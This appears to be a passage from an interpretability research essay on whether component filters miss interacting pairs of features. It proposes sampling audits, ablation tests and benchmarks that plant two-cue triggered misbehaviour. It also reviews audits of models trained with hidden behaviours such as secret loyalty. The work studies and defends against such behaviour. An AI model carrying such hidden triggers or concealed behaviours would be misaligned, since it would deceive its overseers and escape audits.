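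### Testing a random sample of pairs

Researchers can audit the discarded pairs directly by measuring interactions in a random sample of them. Suppose they test 10,000 pairs and find no strong interaction. If a fraction r of all the discarded pairs interacted strongly, the chance of this result would be (1 − r)^10,000, which is 5% when r is about 0.0003. The 95% upper bound on the rate of strong interactions is therefore about 3 in 10,000.

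The 14,336 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B form about 10⁸ pairs, so up to 30,000 pairs could still interact strongly. The table shows how slowly this number falls as the sample grows.

| Pairs tested, none strong | Share of 10⁸ pairs | Strong pairs that could remain (95% bound) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 1% | 300 |
| 10 million | 10% | 28 |
| 95 million | 95% | 0 |

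The first audit takes at most 30,000 runs per prompt and supports the claim that at least 99.97% of pairs do not interact strongly on the prompts tested. That may be enough for a researcher who wants to predict how the network usually behaves from the parts the filter kept.

A random sample is not enough to rule out a single dangerous pair, such as two features that together disable a safeguard. A sample of 10,000 pairs has only a one in 10,000 chance of including that pair. To be 95% sure that no such pair exists, researchers would have to test 95% of all pairs, so sampling would save little work. Even then, they could miss a pair that interacts only on prompts they did not use.

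Sampling unevenly helps if researchers have some idea where interactions are likely. They could test every pair in a small, likely group, such as features that feed the same neuron, and sample the rest at random. Finding no interactions there would be strong evidence about that group, but the bound for the other pairs would still depend on how many of those pairs they sampled.

### Removing everything the filter discarded

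One run per prompt can test the removal of all the discarded parts at once. If the behaviour remains, the parts the filter kept are enough to produce it on those prompts. Vaidvanathan and colleagues proved that the damage from removing a set of parts equals the sum of their single effects plus all the interactions among them, so the test covers interactions of every size.

A null result means only that this total is close to zero. The discarded parts may do nothing, their effects may cancel, or the remaining parts may compensate for their loss. The 118 heads outside the names circuit show how effects could cancel. They help the model when the circuit is intact and hurt it when the circuit is gone. If a researcher moved the circuit's activations gradually from clean to corrupted values, the effect of removing these heads would have to pass through zero. At that point, the test would give a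 null result even though the heads strongly affect the output in other backgrounds.

Removing random halves of the discarded set can expose some cancellation, because a half will often contain one of two opposing parts without the other. Compensation is harder to detect. Suppose a filter kept the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but discarded the backups. Removing the discarded heads would do little damage while the name movers still worked. Removing all the kept heads would stop the behaviour, because the backups would no longer receive information about which name to copy. Both results would suggest that the filter had missed nothing, but the backups could still take over if someone removed only the name movers. A better test removes a few of the kept parts at a time, with and without the discarded set.

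A large effect is also ambiguous. Removing the 118 heads from the intact model lowered the preference for the right name by 1.44, but an average contribution of 0.012 per head would be enough to explain the drop, so it is not evidence that the filter missed a strong pair.

### Planting interactions to test the filter

Geneticists often test methods on simulated data that contain known interactions. *Bayesian Neural Networks for Genetic Association Studies of Complex Disease* (2014) used a program called GAMETES to create pairs of variants that affect a disease with almost no single effects, and measured how often each method found both variants. BEAM, an established method, never reached 25%. *Benchmarking Relief-Based Feature Selection Methods for Bioinformatics Data Mining* (2017) reports that three common filters that score one variable at a time consistently failed to give high ranks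 to the variables in planted two-way interactions.

A similar test for networks would go as follows:

1. Train models to misbehave in response to two cues, with a different pair of cues in each model.
2. Check how often each model misbehaves with both cues, with each cue alone and with neither.
3. Identify the parts inside the network that interact, without using the filter.
4. Have people who do not know the cues run the filter as they normally would.
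5. Report how often the filter kept both parts of the planted pair, only one, or neither.

Step 3 is the hardest. Training determines how the model responds to the cues but not which parts produce the response. Two inputs can also interact even when no two neurons do, as in the earlier XOR example. Researchers would need either a model small enough that they can test every pair or one built around a known circuit.

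The design should vary three things that make an interaction hard to find.

| What varies | Settings | Hardest setting for a filter |
|---|---|---|
| How often one cue alone causes misbehaviour (s) | 0%, 10%, 30%, 50% | 0% |
| Share of the filter's prompts that contain the second cue (q) | 1/2, 1/10, 1/100, 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 |
| Number of parts that can each detect the second cue | 1, 2, 4 | 4 |

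Suppose a model never misbehaves without a cue, misbehaves with probability s when either cue appears alone, and always misbehaves when both appear. If the second cue appears in a fraction q of inputs, the average single effect of the first cue is s + q(1 − 2s). With s = 0 and q = 1/1,000, this is only 0.001. With s = 50%, the cues' effects add up, so those models serve as controls with no interaction. *Reluctant Interaction Modeling* (2019) varied something similar in simulated data, where single effects could explain almost all of the planted interactions, about half of them or very few. To create redundancy, researchers could switch off the main detector at random during training so that other parts learn to do its job, then use ablation to confirm that they have.

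Twenty models for each of the 48 combinations would make 960 models. If the recovery rate were 50%, its standard error would be 11 percentage points for a single combination and about 3 points for one value of s, averaged over the other settings.

The controls matter because a method can find interactions that don't exist. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (2026) planted interacting pairs in data used to train neural networks and boosted trees, and included some data sets with only additive effects. With boosted trees, keeping every pair above a minimum strength gave about three false pairs in each additive run. Most of these disappeared when a pair also had to show the same pattern in a second, independently fitted model.

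### Benchmarks that come close

The nearest existing test is *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), which trained 720 small language models to follow hidden rules. Each model makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car, from ten labelled fields. Its rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. An AI agent tries to work out the rule from ten of the model's decisions and, usually, the output of one interpretability tool.

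The table gives the agent's F1 scores for identifying the right fields in models that were not trained to explain their decisions. F1 combines the share of the true fields that the agent found with the share of its answers that were right. RelP is a refined version of the gradient estimate.

| Fields in the rule | No tool | Sparse autoencoder features | Gradient | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% | 91.7% | 97.5% | 98.6% |
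| 2 | 75.5% | 72.3% | 83.7% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 44.5% | 50.6% | 64.9% | 67.9% |
| 4 | 34.0% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 56.7% |

Gradients helped most, but even RelP did much worse when a rule used more fields. These scores do not measure how often a filter would recover a planted pair, because F1 gives partial credit for finding only one of two fields, the fields are inputs rather than internal parts, and the averages mix rules with different kinds of interaction.

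The released models could still provide a useful first test. Zhong and colleagues chose rules that give roughly equal numbers of yes and no answers. If a rule depends on two independent yes-or-no fields that each split the inputs in half, it can be balanced only if it is an XOR. *Pando* therefore probably includes models with interactions in which neither field has an average effect on its own, and researchers could score those models separately.

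InterpBench, a benchmark of small transformers, comes closer to solving the problem of step 3. For each model, Tracr first compiles a program into a transformer. A second transformer then learns the same computation in the same parts, with weights more like those of an ordinary trained model. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that there is no established way to obtain provably correct circuits for real transformers, which is why researchers use these models.

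But the circuits may contain few interactions. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) annotated 84 circuits and listed 163 components, fewer than two per circuit. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that most of the compiled programs have practically no interactions between a part and the rest of the network. Tracr keeps each variable separate, so an interaction arises only when one operation uses two values that both change, for example to compare two counts. A benchmark for pair searches would need many more programs with such operations.

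*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) offers more realistic behaviours but no known pairs. It includes 56 models trained with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 of these models, and only seven met criteria set in advance. A model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the trigger prompts and clearly more often than an ordinary model. Step 2 is therefore necessary, because if a filter finds nothing in a model that doesn't show the planted behaviour, the filter may not be at fault.

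### How well planted pairs represent natural ones

Planted behaviours can be unrealistically easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) detected traces of the planted behaviour in 33 models and judged these traces artificially strong compared with those left by ordinary training. It recommends mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training set.

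Mixing in unrelated data is an unreliable remedy, according to Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026). They used seven training methods to give models one of three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. In eight comparisons, mixing in unrelated data made the habit harder to detect in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four.

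The training method made a much larger difference. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified the habit 41.1% of the time in models trained directly on the habit and 16.3% of the time in models that learned it by imitating those models' answers. The study did not plant interacting pairs, but a recovery rate for pairs could easily depend on the training method too. Researchers should therefore plant each pair in several ways and report the range of recovery rates.

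Planting can also make a behaviour unrealistically hard to find. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that fail on their simple rules are unlikely to succeed in real audits. But Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that the original training had damaged the *Pando* models' general abilities. They retrained 80 of the models with a gentler method. One tool, the logit lens, tended to improve more at revealing a model's rule when the model regained more of its general abilities. Some of the failures in *Pando* may therefore come from damaged models, so a recovery rate on planted pairs could be too low as well as too high.

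The estimate also depends on which pairs are planted. Suppose a search finds 12 interacting pairs in an ordinary network and recovers 60% of planted pairs. Dividing 12 by 0.6 suggests a total of 20 pairs, of which the search missed eight. This works only if natural pairs are about as easy to find as planted ones. If most natural pairs have weaker single effects or more backups than the planted ones, the search missed more than eight. Geneticists' simulations had the same weakness, because their results depended partly on which interactions the researchers considered plausible.

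Researchers can partly avoid this problem by also testing filters on interactions that arose in ordinary training, which nobody chose to suit a benchmark. Examples include the interactions between the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small and between the two rows in DNABERT-2. But few such interactions are known, and they come from only a handful of models, so these tests can reveal a bad filter more easily than they can show that a filter is safe.
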